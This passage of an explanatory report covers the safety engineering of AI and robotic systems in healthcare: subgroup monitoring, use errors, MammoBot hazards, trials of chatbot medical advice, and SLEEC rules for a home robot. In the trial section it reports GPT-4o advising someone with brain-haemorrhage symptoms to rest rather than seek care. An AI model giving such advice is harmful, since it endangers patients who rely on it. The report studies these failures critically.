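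In the Toronto data, performance losses varied by patient group. When one hospital changed how often it ordered the two blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. With one of the tests, it fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system. A model moved from community hospitals to academic ones became less accurate for patients aged 65 or older, with mixed results for younger patients. Subasri and colleagues calculated uncertainty by retraining the model five times from different starting points. This leaves out the uncertainty due to small numbers of patients, so figures for small groups could be some way off.

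To monitor by group, a hospital must first decide which groups matter and record who belongs to them. Some groups are obvious in advance, such as those defined by age, sex or ethnicity. Others are not, and Ji, Alaa and Sontag, in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, developed an algorithm that can find a subpopulation in which an older model no longer performs best. The hospital also needs enough cases in each group. Luis and colleagues used at least 400 X-rays per group, and the number follows from the usual formula for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence:

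$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384 .$$

Estimating it to within two points takes about 2,400 scans. A hospital that takes 200 scans a week, 5% of them from a minority group, needs 40 weeks to collect 400 scans from that group. Collecting as many from a smaller subgroup, such as older women in that minority, takes longer still. Meanwhile, patients in the group face a risk the hospital cannot yet measure. The hospital could shorten the wait by rereading a larger share of their scans, which adds work for radiologists, or by pooling data with other hospitals.

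Both the recording and the pooling reduce privacy. A hospital can't check whether its AI works equally well for patients of different ethnic origin, or with and without a disability, unless it stores these facts with their results. Many people would rather it didn't, some for good historical reasons. The care company would need to record which users have slurred speech, and probably keep recordings of their voices at home. Smaller groups are also easier to identify. For this reason, Subasri and colleagues suppress any count of ten or fewer patients, so the smallest groups are the most likely to be missing from the published figures.

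The FAMOS service reduces the exposure by processing images inside each hospital and sending out only aggregated results. It also deletes its raw monitoring data after 30 days. This protects patients, but the researchers extracted the data from one of the two trusts after the 30 days had passed, so they could not repeat their analysis of the images and the AI's answers there. A hospital that waits 40 weeks for enough cases from a minority group has the same problem, because it would have to keep at least each patient's group, the AI's answer and the eventual diagnosis for most of a year. Patients in that group should have a say in whether the check is worth the exposure.

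## User error and foreseeable misuse

Retraining and recalibration can make a system's model of its surroundings accurate again, but they do not help when a user gives the system wrong information or presses the wrong button. Safety engineers usually call such an event a "use error," which means only that something went wrong while someone was using the device. An investigator still has to find out why, whereas the everyday term, "user error," implies that the person was the cause.

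The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows why it matters whether an accident is called user error. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) recounts that the machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data, went back to change a value, and returned to the end so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The design allowed such edits, and the screen showed almost nothing about the machine's internal state. An investigator looking for user error could blame the fast typing, tell operators to slow down, and overlook that the machine should not have fired with values it had not processed. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) names two further causes that no operator controlled. The manufacturer had removed hardware interlocks that would have shut the machine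 down after certain faults, and nobody had told the Therac-25's designers about earlier faults on its predecessor, the Therac-20.

Foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary behaviour, and makers have legal duties concerning it. Developers of general chatbots can foresee medical use, even if they state that their chatbots are not medical devices. *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (Science News) reports that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day.

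### Kinds of use error

A slip is a wrong action with the right intention, as when a radiographer means to click "pause" but clicks "continue". In a mistake, the action goes as planned, but the plan rests on a false belief. For example, the user of the home robot may wrongly believe she has taken her tablets and tell it to cancel the reminder.

People also take deliberate shortcuts. For example, a radiographer running late dismisses a warning from the robot's self-check because the last ten warnings were false alarms. She intends the act but not the harm that may follow, so this still counts as a use error. Mode confusion is a false belief about what the system is doing. For example, a driver may take her hands off the wheel because she thinks the car is steering, when it is only holding its speed. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when the user had good reason, or the ability,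 to reject it. For example, a doctor may drop a correct diagnosis because an AI model suggests another.

The same act can belong to several of these kinds. If the home robot's user presses "tablets taken" when she has not taken them, she may have aimed for the button beside it, misremembered, or wanted the robot to leave her alone, and the robot registers the same press in each case. Larger buttons would help with the slip, and a pillbox that detects when it is opened would help with the mistake. If she wants to be left alone, the designer should probably look at how often the robot reminds her.

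### A mistake as a change in the environment

Engineers can analyse some use errors without deciding whose fault they are, by treating the user as part of the machine's environment, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Therac-25. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* represents the nurse's expected sequence of key presses as a set of states $Q$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of permitted steps $R$ between states. A use error is an extra step. If $d$ is a set of such steps and $q_0$ is the starting state, the nurse who can make these errors is

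$$E_d = \langle Q,\; A,\; R \cup d,\; q_0 \rangle ,$$

and the machine $M$ tolerates the errors if $M \parallel E_d \models P$. Here $P$ requires the part that flattens the X-ray beam to be in place whenever the machine fires X-rays. An extra step can occur any number of times. A single added arrow that leads from "mode chosen" back to itself when the nurse presses Enter therefore covers one needless press, two, or twenty.

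The Therac-25 model tolerates a nurse who repeatedly presses Enter or the Up arrow after choosing a mode. It fails when she goes back, chooses the other mode and fires the beam before the hardware has adjusted, as in the sequence that Zhang and colleagues found. The Therac-20, analysed with the same nurse and the same property, tolerates every set of errors that the Therac-25 tolerates, plus some others. With the Therac-25's software bug fixed, the two machines are equally robust.

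The number of possible sets of errors grows exponentially with the size of the model. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a small factory example with 101 possible extra steps and therefore $2^{101}$ sets. Most are physically impossible, such as a machine that delivers parts it never received. The paper's method asks a language model to list the plausible steps and then checks every combination of those by computer. In the factory example GPT-5.2 listed 18, which leaves $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ sets, and the factory's controller proved robust to 15 of the 18 steps. The paper also applies the method to the Therac-25. The proof covers only the errors on the list, so if the language model omits the possibility that an operator edits very fast, the check will miss it.

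This approach also works only when an error appears as an unexpected action, and over-reliance often does not. A radiographer who approves an unsafe plan without reading it presses the same button, at the same point in the process, as one who has carefully read a safe plan.

### Errors around a mammography robot

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) looked for errors of both kinds in MammoBot, a robot that some of the York researchers behind the home robot are developing. Its two arms support women with reduced upper-body strength while an X-ray machine images the breast. Radiographers cannot hold the women up because of the radiation, and the team cites estimates that tens of thousands of eligible women in the UK face substantial barriers to screening. A patient would use the robot about once every three years, so she can't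 learn how it behaves through practice.

The team divided a session into eight stages with the help of radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience of impaired mobility. For each step, they asked what would happen if the robot's action were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value, and then what the people involved might do that was unsafe. They identified 35 unsafe actions, 19 of which they rated as high hazards, and seven patterns of error that can occur at any stage. Radiographers' errors mostly concerned timing, attention and trust in the automation. Patients' errors came from movement, discomfort, misunderstanding or difficulty in speaking up. Two of the seven patterns, ambiguous feedback from the system and the user's physical or cognitive limits, are hard to call the user's fault.

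This analysis rests on a modelled workflow and expert judgement. The team had tested the prototype on a mannequin and with one of its own members but not with patients, so the analysis shows where errors could occur but not how often they will.

### What people do with AI advice

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that measured how often things go wrong. Its 1,298 participants, chosen to resemble the UK's adult population, received scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to decide what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, which for most was a search engine.

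Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and recommended a suitable next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They did no better than the control group on either measure and did worse at naming the condition, which people who searched the web did over 40% of the time, according to Science News.

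The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, while the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Two participants described symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported suddenly having the worst headache ever, and the model correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other reported a terrible headache and was told to rest in a dark room. The second person made no obvious mistake, since a layperson has no reason to know that sudden onset is an important warning sign of this kind of bleeding, and the model did not find out whether the headache had started suddenly.

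The trial has two limitations. The participants were not ill, so they had no symptoms of their own to check when a model asked a question that the scenario didn't answer. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. Greater medical knowledge by itself would probably not have closed the gap in naming conditions, since the models already scored about 95% when tested alone.

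Asking questions seems to help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an AI agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user, with either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions the agent chose. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate, with an answer counted as correct if the true diagnosis was among the agent's first five suggestions. The two styles of interview did not differ significantly. The researchers work at Google, and they could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. They scored the agent's suggestions and not what people then did, so the result addresses the missing information in the Oxford trial but not the participants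 who ignored good advice.

Physicians can have the opposite problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers that physicians gave before and after seeing a language model's answer. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched in 64.3% of cases. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the original answer in 64.6%. If the physician judged that at least one cited source supported the model's answer, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%.

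Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is the one that is right. Let $w$ be the share of disagreements in which the model is right and the physician wrong, and assume that the physician is right in the rest. Supporting citations then improve the final answers if

$$0.43\,w > 0.57\,(1-w), \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 0.57 .$$

If the model is right in 70% of disagreements, citations help overall, though they also lead physicians to abandon more correct diagnoses. This calculation assumes that the citations caused the change. But this may not hold, because the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, and those who already leaned towards the model's answer may have judged more generously.

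People are also slow to notice when a previously good system turns bad. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for this. The paper reports no new trial and reanalyses five published studies with 1,074 participants. In one, chess players received advice whose accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 moves. Before the drop, 69.6% of their final choices were good moves. This fell to 20.8% over the next five moves, about as low as the accuracy of the advice, and recovered to 32.8% over the last five. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not deteriorate in the same way. Measured like the resilience curves of the home robot, the average share of normal performance that survived was

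$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.208}{0.696} + \frac{0.328}{0.696}\right) \approx 0.385 .$$

Liu could calculate individual recovery for 48 players, and only 4 of them returned to 90% of their earlier level. Ten moves is a short time to recover, and few real systems deteriorate so suddenly.

Expertise and training offer only limited protection against wrong AI advice. In another of the studies, dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years of experience answered 51.0% of certain cases correctly before seeing wrong advice and 43.9% afterwards. A tutorial in a third study helped people judge their own performance more accurately but did not measurably improve their answers when the AI was wrong. Teaching people to distrust AI is not a good solution either. In a study of judgements about art, the participants who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

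### Five design responses

The surest response to user error is to prevent it. MammoBot's revised requirements lock the X-ray until the patient's posture is stable, her arms are still, she has assented and the radiographer has confirmed, all at once. This protects the patient from a needless dose of radiation even if the radiographer is rushed, but it restricts what both of them can do. A woman with a tremor may never hold still for the required time, and the lock would then exclude someone the robot is meant to help. The requirements forbid manual overrides of safety constraints, so the team would have to set the threshold for stillness with such patients in mind. An interview like SymptomAI's can also prevent errors, but it reduces the user's privacy because she discloses more about her health than she would have volunteered.

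A system can ask for confirmation before it acts. This protects people against slips, because a person who pressed the wrong button will usually notice when she reads what she is about to do. It does little against mistakes, because a woman who is wrongly sure she took her tablets will confirm that she did. Repeated questions also strain a person's dignity by treating a competent adult as someone who can't be trusted, and she will soon answer yes without reading. If she gives a home robot 40 commands a day and one in 200 is a slip, confirming every command means 200 questions for each slip caught. If only two of the 40 commands have effects that the robot can't reverse, confirming just those takes two questions a day and still catches the slips that matter most. MammoBot's requirements also allow confirmation from more than one source, which is better than a second click from the same hurried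 person.

Undo lets people act freely and repair the result. It suits the reversible commands that need no confirmation, but it is useless for an X-ray exposure or a video already sent to a stranger. The Therac-25 also shows that a bad undo can be worse than none. Its operators noticed a wrong value and corrected it, and the screen showed the correction, but the machine did not apply it. An undo function must therefore reverse the machine's state and show whether it has finished. Undo can also conflict with privacy, because the system has to keep what it would restore, while a user who deletes a recording of her bathroom may reasonably expect it to be gone.

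Some systems try to detect inattention, which matters most when a person supervises automation that seldom fails. At 110 km/h, a driver who looks at her phone for five seconds travels about 150 metres without seeing the road. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect whether she is holding it, but not whether she is looking ahead. A camera can track her eyes, although she may look at the road while thinking about something else. The camera protects her and everyone around the car, but it films her face for as long as she drives. Processing the images inside the car and deleting them immediately reduces the intrusion, but crash investigators and insurers will have reasons to want them kept.

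The MammoBot team largely avoids monitoring the radiographer. It requires the robot to recheck the patient's posture after any interruption or unexpected movement, so a lapse in the radiographer's attention matters less. The robot does have to track the patient, but it uses thermal sensors because ordinary cameras would collect identifiable images of her.

The system can also correct the error silently. If the user of a home robot orders ten bags of salt when she has bought one a month for years, the robot could order one. This saves her money and spares her embarrassment, so it may respect her dignity better than asking her would. But she may have wanted ten, perhaps for an icy path, and she can't object to a correction she doesn't know about. Silent correction is defensible for slips when the intended meaning is obvious, especially if she can see the change later and reverse it. It is much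 harder to defend when the robot replaces her belief with its own. Silent corrections also hide patterns of error from her. She might want to know if she is making three times as many errors as last year, but she might not want the robot to tell her doctor.

Designers can easily overlook these costs because hazard ratings rarely measure them. The MammoBot analysis rates hazards on four levels, and the only one for non-physical harm is "annoyance". It gives this rating to a robot that fails to release a patient on time, leaving her immobilised for longer than necessary. Many people would call that a violation of dignity. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is too coarse and that small harms can build up into deep distress, and plan richer categories.

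### When a lucid user refuses help

Suppose the home robot's user trips in her kitchen and hits her head. The microphone works. She says clearly that she is all right and that the robot must not call anyone. The robot has a list of her medicines, which includes a blood thinner, and its software judges that she needs a hospital scan. One could argue that her refusal is an error like any other and that the robot should correct it:

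1. The user needs help.
2. To refuse help that one needs is a use error.
3. A system should correct a use error when it can.
4. Calling for help is an acceptable way to correct this one.
5. Therefore the robot should call for help.

The software predicts that she needs help, and it may be wrong. The models in the Oxford trial chose a correct course of action only 56.3% of the time even when they were given the whole scenario, and a robot in a kitchen has less information. Still, newer systems are probably better, and a blow to the head of someone on blood thinners would worry most doctors. This objection defeats the argument in many cases, but probably not in this one.

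The claim that her refusal is a use error is the weakest part. A use error leads to a result that neither the user nor the designer intended, and she intends that nobody should come. A defender can reply that she also intends to stay alive and in her own home, and that the refusal endangers both. This is a good reply if she has forgotten the blood thinner, because her refusal is then a mistake based on a false belief. The remedy is to tell her that the medicine can turn a bump into a bleed that she can't yet feel, and ask again. If she understands this and still refuses, the robot has no false belief left to correct, and she is only weighing the risk differently from the designer. If that counts as an error, her decision to live alone might be one too.

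It is also doubtful that a system should correct every use error it can. MammoBot's requirements let the patient stop the session at any time, and nothing in the system may bypass her request. The robot does not assess whether stopping is wise, although an abandoned session could leave a cancer undetected. The team rates a stop request that the robot misses as a high hazard and an accidental stop as a low one. MammoBot shows that safety engineers can give a refusal priority over a medical benefit, but it doesn't settle the case of the fall, because a patient can usually return for another mammogram, whereas a bleed in the brain may need urgent treatment. The case for intervening is stronger when other people are in danger. If a user refused a call to the fire brigade while her kitchen burned, her neighbours' safety would count against her refusal.

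Even if the robot should do something, calling an ambulance may be the wrong correction. The crew could judge her condition far better than the robot can, but she would refuse them too, and they can't treat a competent adult against her will. She may also conclude that the robot doesn't listen and unplug it, and then it won't be there to help if a fall knocks her unconscious. The robot has milder options, such as offering to ring her daughter or asking again in 15 minutes.

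These objections depend on her being lucid, and the blow that makes help necessary may also have impaired her judgement. The robot could ask her what day it is, but she has a mild cognitive impairment and may not know that even on a good morning. It would have to compare her answers with her usual ones, which means keeping a record of how well she thinks. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions, and others may not treat her as incapable merely because a decision is unwise. A rule for calling help after a fall should follow the same principle, so the robot should not treat its disagreement with her refusal as evidence of confusion. It can use other evidence, such as speech that has become slurred since the fall or an answer that does not fit the question.

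## Norms written as rules with exceptions

A robot can treat a lucid user's refusal as binding only if its designers turn "respect her autonomy" into terms that its software can check. They can write a rule with explicit exceptions, or train the robot on examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Researchers on SLEEC norms mostly start from written rules, partly because software can search them for errors before anyone builds the robot.

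### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) summarises the usual procedure for writing such rules, which Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2022. Philosophers, lawyers and experts in the field of use name the principles at stake and list what the system can sense and do. They draft a rule, look for clashes between it and the system's capabilities, and revise it until they find none.

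For the home robot, the principle is autonomy, which no sensor can detect. Calinescu and colleagues therefore use a proxy, something the robot can detect that captures part of the principle. Their proxy is the user's assent. The robot asks her whether she agrees to a call, and its speech recognition sets a yes-or-no measure named humanAssents. The rule refers only to that measure.

The proxy, humanAssents, is much narrower than the principle of autonomy. A woman who told her family last month that she never wants an ambulance for a fall has exercised her autonomy, but humanAssents does not record that. It also does not record whether she remembered her blood thinner when she answered. It has only two values, so the rule cannot distinguish a clear "no" from silence.

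The list of capabilities also shapes the norms. A camera that recognises a fall raises questions about the privacy of the user and her visitors. A robot that can tell when someone is unwell has a duty of care, so it needs a way to summon help. If a rule needs something the robot cannot do, the team must add the capability or give up the rule.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), engineers first model the system's goals, including normative ones, and software then translates the model into SLEEC rules. This lets lawyers and medical staff, who rarely read goal diagrams, review the rules.

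### How a rule works

A SLEEC rule has the form

$$\textbf{when } e \textbf{ and } p \textbf{ then } r \textbf{ within } t \textbf{ unless } q \textbf{ then } r' .$$

The trigger $e$ is an event, such as a fall. The guard $p$ is an optional condition on measures, the response $r$ is an event that the robot must bring about (or avoid), and $t$ is an optional time limit. The defeater consists of the condition $q$ and an optional replacement response $r'$. By convention, events start with a capital letter and measures with a small one. Calinescu and colleagues give these three rules for the home robot:

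| Rule | When | Then | Unless | In which case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser within 10 minutes | userOccupied | RemindLater |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | | |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | not humanAssents | no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

As *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* points out, such rules limit how the robot may respond to particular conditions while it cooks pasta or fetches a pan, but they do not set its goals.

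Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define exactly when a system obeys a rule. They describe its behaviour as a sequence of moments, each with a clock time $\delta_i$, the events that occur then and the values of all measures. If a rule triggers at $\delta_i$ and requires $r$ within $t$, the system obeys it if $r$ occurs at some moment $\delta_j$ with

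$$\delta_i \le \delta_j \le \delta_i + t .$$

If the rule bars $r$ for $t$, then $r$ must not occur during that interval, after which the rule no longer applies. A rule without a time limit applies only at the instant of the trigger. The language also has an "otherwise" clause for missed deadlines, so a team could require the robot to inform the user within 10 minutes, and otherwise to alert a carer.

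In this definition, the guard and the defeater depend on the measures' values at the moment of the trigger. That is awkward for R3, because the robot has not yet asked the user anything when it detects a fall. The designers could define HumanOnFloor as occurring once the robot has detected the fall and finished asking, but then the four minutes start later. Calinescu and colleagues print a sample run in which the robot reads humanAssents just before it calls, minutes after the fall. Checking her assent at the trigger and checking it just before the call can give different results if she changes her mind in between, so a team has to decide which its software does.

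### The meaning of "unless"

In everyday speech, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests that it keeps them closed if she is. Troquard and colleagues argue that this is only a suggestion and not part of the meaning. Their test is whether a speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradicting herself. One can say that Ana will be at a meeting unless she is in Rome, then add that she might join by video from there, and the two statements are perfectly consistent. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and translate "$\varphi$ unless $\psi$" as

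$$\neg\psi \rightarrow \varphi ,$$

that is, if $\psi$ is false then $\varphi$. When $\psi$ is true, the formula requires nothing.

This matters for privacy. A team that writes "when the user asks, open the curtains, unless she is undressed" has released the robot from its duty to open them but has not forbidden it to do so. To protect her, the rule needs a replacement response. With one, "$\varphi$ unless $\psi$, in which case $\chi$" becomes

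$$(\neg\psi \rightarrow \varphi) \wedge (\psi \rightarrow \chi) .$$

Troquard and colleagues work through a nursing-home rule with two exceptions. The robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Let $a$ mean that she asks, $d$ that she is dressed and $h$ that she is highly distressed, and let $o$, $n$ and $s$ be the duties to open, not to open, and to explain. The rule becomes

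$$(a \wedge d \rightarrow o) \wedge (a \wedge \neg d \wedge \neg h \rightarrow n \wedge s) \wedge (a \wedge \neg d \wedge h \rightarrow o) .$$

Distress is a matter of degree, but a yes-or-no measure makes the robot switch from refusing to opening at a single threshold. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) instead represent SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, and argue that this helps to resolve ethical dilemmas.

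When a rule has several exceptions, their order matters, but researchers interpret that order differently. Calinescu and colleagues and Feng and colleagues apply the last exception that is true. Troquard and colleagues nest the exceptions, so a later one counts only if all the earlier ones are true. The curtain rule gives the same result under both interpretations, but some other rules do not. The University of Toronto hosts a public repository of SLEEC rules, written in both plain language and the rule language, with versions from before and after validation. One entry, *CSI Cobot*, concerns a wheeled factory robot with an arm that works beside people. When moving, the robot must avoid bumping into anyone. If a person is in its route or too close, it must adjust the route, and if it has bumped into someone, it must ask whether that person is safe.

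Suppose a worker who was never in the robot's route steps backwards into it from the side. If the last true exception applies, the robot asks whether she is all right. If the exceptions are nested, the later ones are ignored because the first is false, so the robot only has to keep avoiding bumps. A company that tests its rules under one reading and runs them under the other would not discover the mismatch until somebody had been hit.

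Troquard and colleagues also ask how hard it is to tell whether a duty follows from a set of rules. The problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof encodes a standard hard puzzle as rules. The rule "if not $A$ then $C$, unless $B$" is equivalent to "$A$ or $B$ or $C$", and computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve all puzzles built from such three-part clauses. The problem is easy if every condition is a negated fact and every response is a positive duty. It is also easy for a robot that has already read all the measures its rules mention, since it only has to look up which conditions hold. The difficulty affects designers who want to know what their rules imply across all situations.

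### A refusal, a fire and a repair

R2 and R3 look sensible separately. Suppose that the user falls, answers the robot and refuses a call. R3 then bars the call for a period $B$. If the smoke alarm sounds $s$ minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call between $s$ and $s+2$. The robot cannot obey both rules if the ban covers the whole of that interval, which happens when

$$s + 2 \le B .$$

With a 4-minute ban, the rules conflict whenever the alarm comes within 2 minutes of the fall. If it comes at minute 3, the rules are consistent, because the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call by minute 5. But the woman then waits a minute on the floor of a smoky kitchen for no good reason.

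Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the ban as 4 minutes in their table of rules but 3 minutes in their text. They also write that the clash can occur at any time in the three minutes after the fall, but with a 3-minute ban, the formula gives a clash only in the first minute.

Their repair cuts the ban to 1 minute. Since R2 allows 2 minutes, the robot can always call after the ban ends, and any ban shorter than 2 minutes would have worked. They also fix a second problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 bars the call she needs and never requires one afterwards. The repaired rule, R3′, adds a measure named userResponsive and bars the call only if the user responds and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting any reaction.

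R3′ achieves the repair's aim, but it protects a conscious user's refusal for only one minute. If she says no at minute 0, the ban ends at minute 1, after which no rule requires or forbids a call. A robot whose planner favours getting help quickly can then call at minute 2 and still comply with R3′. A fire within a few minutes of a fall is rare, but planning for it has shortened her protection after every fall.

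The description of the robot's software also differs from R3′. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that blocks the call after a fall unless the user assents or something of higher priority, such as a smoke alarm, applies. This would protect her refusal for longer, but it would also block the call for an unconscious user, which is the fault R3′ was supposed to remove. A team can therefore correct a written rule and still reintroduce the fault in the code.

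Ideally, a fire would override the refusal, which would otherwise stay in force. But the published grammar of the rule language has no way to rank one rule above another, and an exception for smoke would not help if the robot evaluates it at the moment of the fall, before the alarm sounds. The robot could instead issue the event HumanOnFloor again every minute while she is on the floor, with the one-minute ban applying only if no smoke alarm is sounding. Each refusal would then renew the ban. If an alarm started and kept sounding, the current ban would end within a minute, leaving at least another minute for the call.

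Even this version has a conflict. If she does not respond at first, the rule requires the robot to call within four minutes, but if she wakes and refuses before it has called, the renewed bans forbid the call. The team would have to decide whether someone who has just been unconscious can validly refuse, a medical and ethical question that adjusting the time limits cannot answer.

### Four faults and two kinds of checker

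For a set of rules $R$, $\mathcal{L}(R)$ is the set of all sequences of events and measures that obey every rule in $R$. Feng and colleagues use $\mathcal{L}(R)$ to define the faults that a checker looks for. The examples in the table are about the home robot.

| Fault | Meaning | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, every possible next step leads to a broken rule | A history that has broken no rule has no continuation in $\mathcal{L}(R)$ | A refusal under R3, then a smoke alarm a minute later |
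| Redundancy | Removing rule $r$ changes nothing | $\mathcal{L}(R \setminus \{r\}) \subseteq \mathcal{L}(R)$ | An extra rule requiring a call within 5 minutes of a smoke alarm |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow a harmful behaviour $c$ | $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(c) \neq \emptyset$ | Under R3′, a call two minutes after a lucid refusal |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules exclude a behaviour $g$ that the system needs | $\mathcal{L}(R) \cap \mathcal{L}(g) = \emptyset$ | Under R3, a prompt call for an unconscious user |

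The last two require someone to have written down $c$ or $g$. A checker will not report that R3′ allows a call despite a refusal unless the team has listed such a call as a concern.

One kind of checker uses process algebra, a notation for systems that interact by taking part in shared events. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) develops this method. Each rule becomes a small process, and a special event, "tock", marks the passing of one unit of time. The checker runs two rules together and searches for a state in which they cannot continue. For R2 and the original R3, the fall and refusal come first, followed by the alarm and two tocks. R2 then blocks another tock until the call is made, but R3 forbids the call, so nothing more can happen. The checker reports the sequence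 that led to this state. The tool SLEECVAL automates the search and also detects pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

This method compares rules in pairs, so it can miss conflicts among three. Suppose the team adds a rule that bars a call in the first minute after a smoke alarm, so that the user has time to cancel if she has only burned the toast. The system can still satisfy R2 by calling in the second minute. But if she falls one minute after the alarm and refuses help, R3′ bars a call in the second minute too. The three rules then conflict, although any two of them are compatible.

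The other kind of checker examines the whole set of rules at once. Feng and colleagues translate every rule into a logical formula about events and their times, and a satisfiability checker searches for a sequence of events that makes all the formulas true. To test for over-restrictiveness, they add the behaviour the system needs and see whether any sequence remains. If none does, the checker produces a proof, which their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, uses to find and highlight the clauses responsible. To test for insufficiency, they add the harmful behaviour. Any sequence the checker then finds is an example of how the harm can happen while the system obeys every rule. To test a rule for redundancy, they look for a sequence that breaks it but obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule is redundant.

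Conflicts that arise only in particular situations are harder to detect, because the program must find a history of events that cannot continue without breaking a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC checks for moments when a rule triggers while other rules already block its response. The conflicts it reports are real, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it misses those that arise only later, through an event that another rule forces, so finding no conflicts does not prove that there are none.

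### What the checkers found

Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 233 rules for nine systems, including the home robot, a robot that helps people dress, the DAISY triage system, the ASPEN forest drones and a system that monitors drivers' attention. Eight stakeholders, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand before the test. The tool took 20 to 50 seconds per system on an ordinary laptop.

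The study's summary gives 62 problems, but the results for the nine systems add up to 68: 38 cases of insufficiency (gaps in the rules), 20 conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness, where rules got in the way of the system's purpose. The driver-monitoring rules, for example, prevented the system from achieving two of its main purposes. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 problems for what appear to be the same 233 rules. The totals are therefore uncertain, but in the results for the nine systems more than half of the problems were gaps.

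Each conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so it would arise only in unusual circumstances. People reading a list of rules would easily miss such conflicts, and the reviewers here did miss them. The tool also flagged six concerns that the stakeholders judged spurious, because the harm had been described too broadly. In some cases the stakeholders had to debate whether a behaviour was harmful at all, such as letting patients disconnect the sensors that track their health.

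All the stakeholders were co-authors of the study, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool. A team with no stake in the method might find the tool less helpful. The study had no control group, so it shows that the tool finds real problems but not how many a careful team would find without it.

Kolyakov and colleagues improved the tool's explanations after users complained that it displayed too much. For one conflict in the home robot's rules, the old version listed 15 measures and the new one listed only the 3 that mattered. Four people tried both versions, and all were quicker with the new one. However, each person used the two versions on different systems, which may explain part of the difference.

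When the stakeholders repaired their rules, about 60% of the changes added a new rule and only 10% deleted one. Rule sets therefore tend to grow with repair, and each addition can cause new problems. In *CSI Cobot*, for example, one original rule requires the moving robot to stop if a person is in range, unless she has re-enabled it, in which case it must continue its task. To address a concern the tool had flagged, the stakeholders added a rule that the robot must not continue its task if it is working and a person is in range. If the robot is working and moving, and a person in range has re-enabled it, it must now both continue and not continue. The tool had found no conflicts in the original rules. Since a check takes half a minute, a team should repeat it after every repair.

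Two other additions to the same rules show that a checker can miss a conflict that depends on what the names mean. If a person acts unpredictably, the robot must stop its action, and if a route is free, it must also move away from her. These duties conflict if stopping an action includes standing still, but the checker reports nothing because it treats RobotStopAction and MoveAwayFromHuman as unrelated names. The formula for the curtain rule has the same weakness. It treats the duty to open and the duty not to open as separate variables, so a program will accept both at once until someone adds that they exclude each other.

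The repository also lists who wrote the factory robot's rules: a computer scientist, an engineer and two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also has a background in law. The list includes no factory worker, although a worker would probably know best how people move around such a machine.

### Language models as debugging aids

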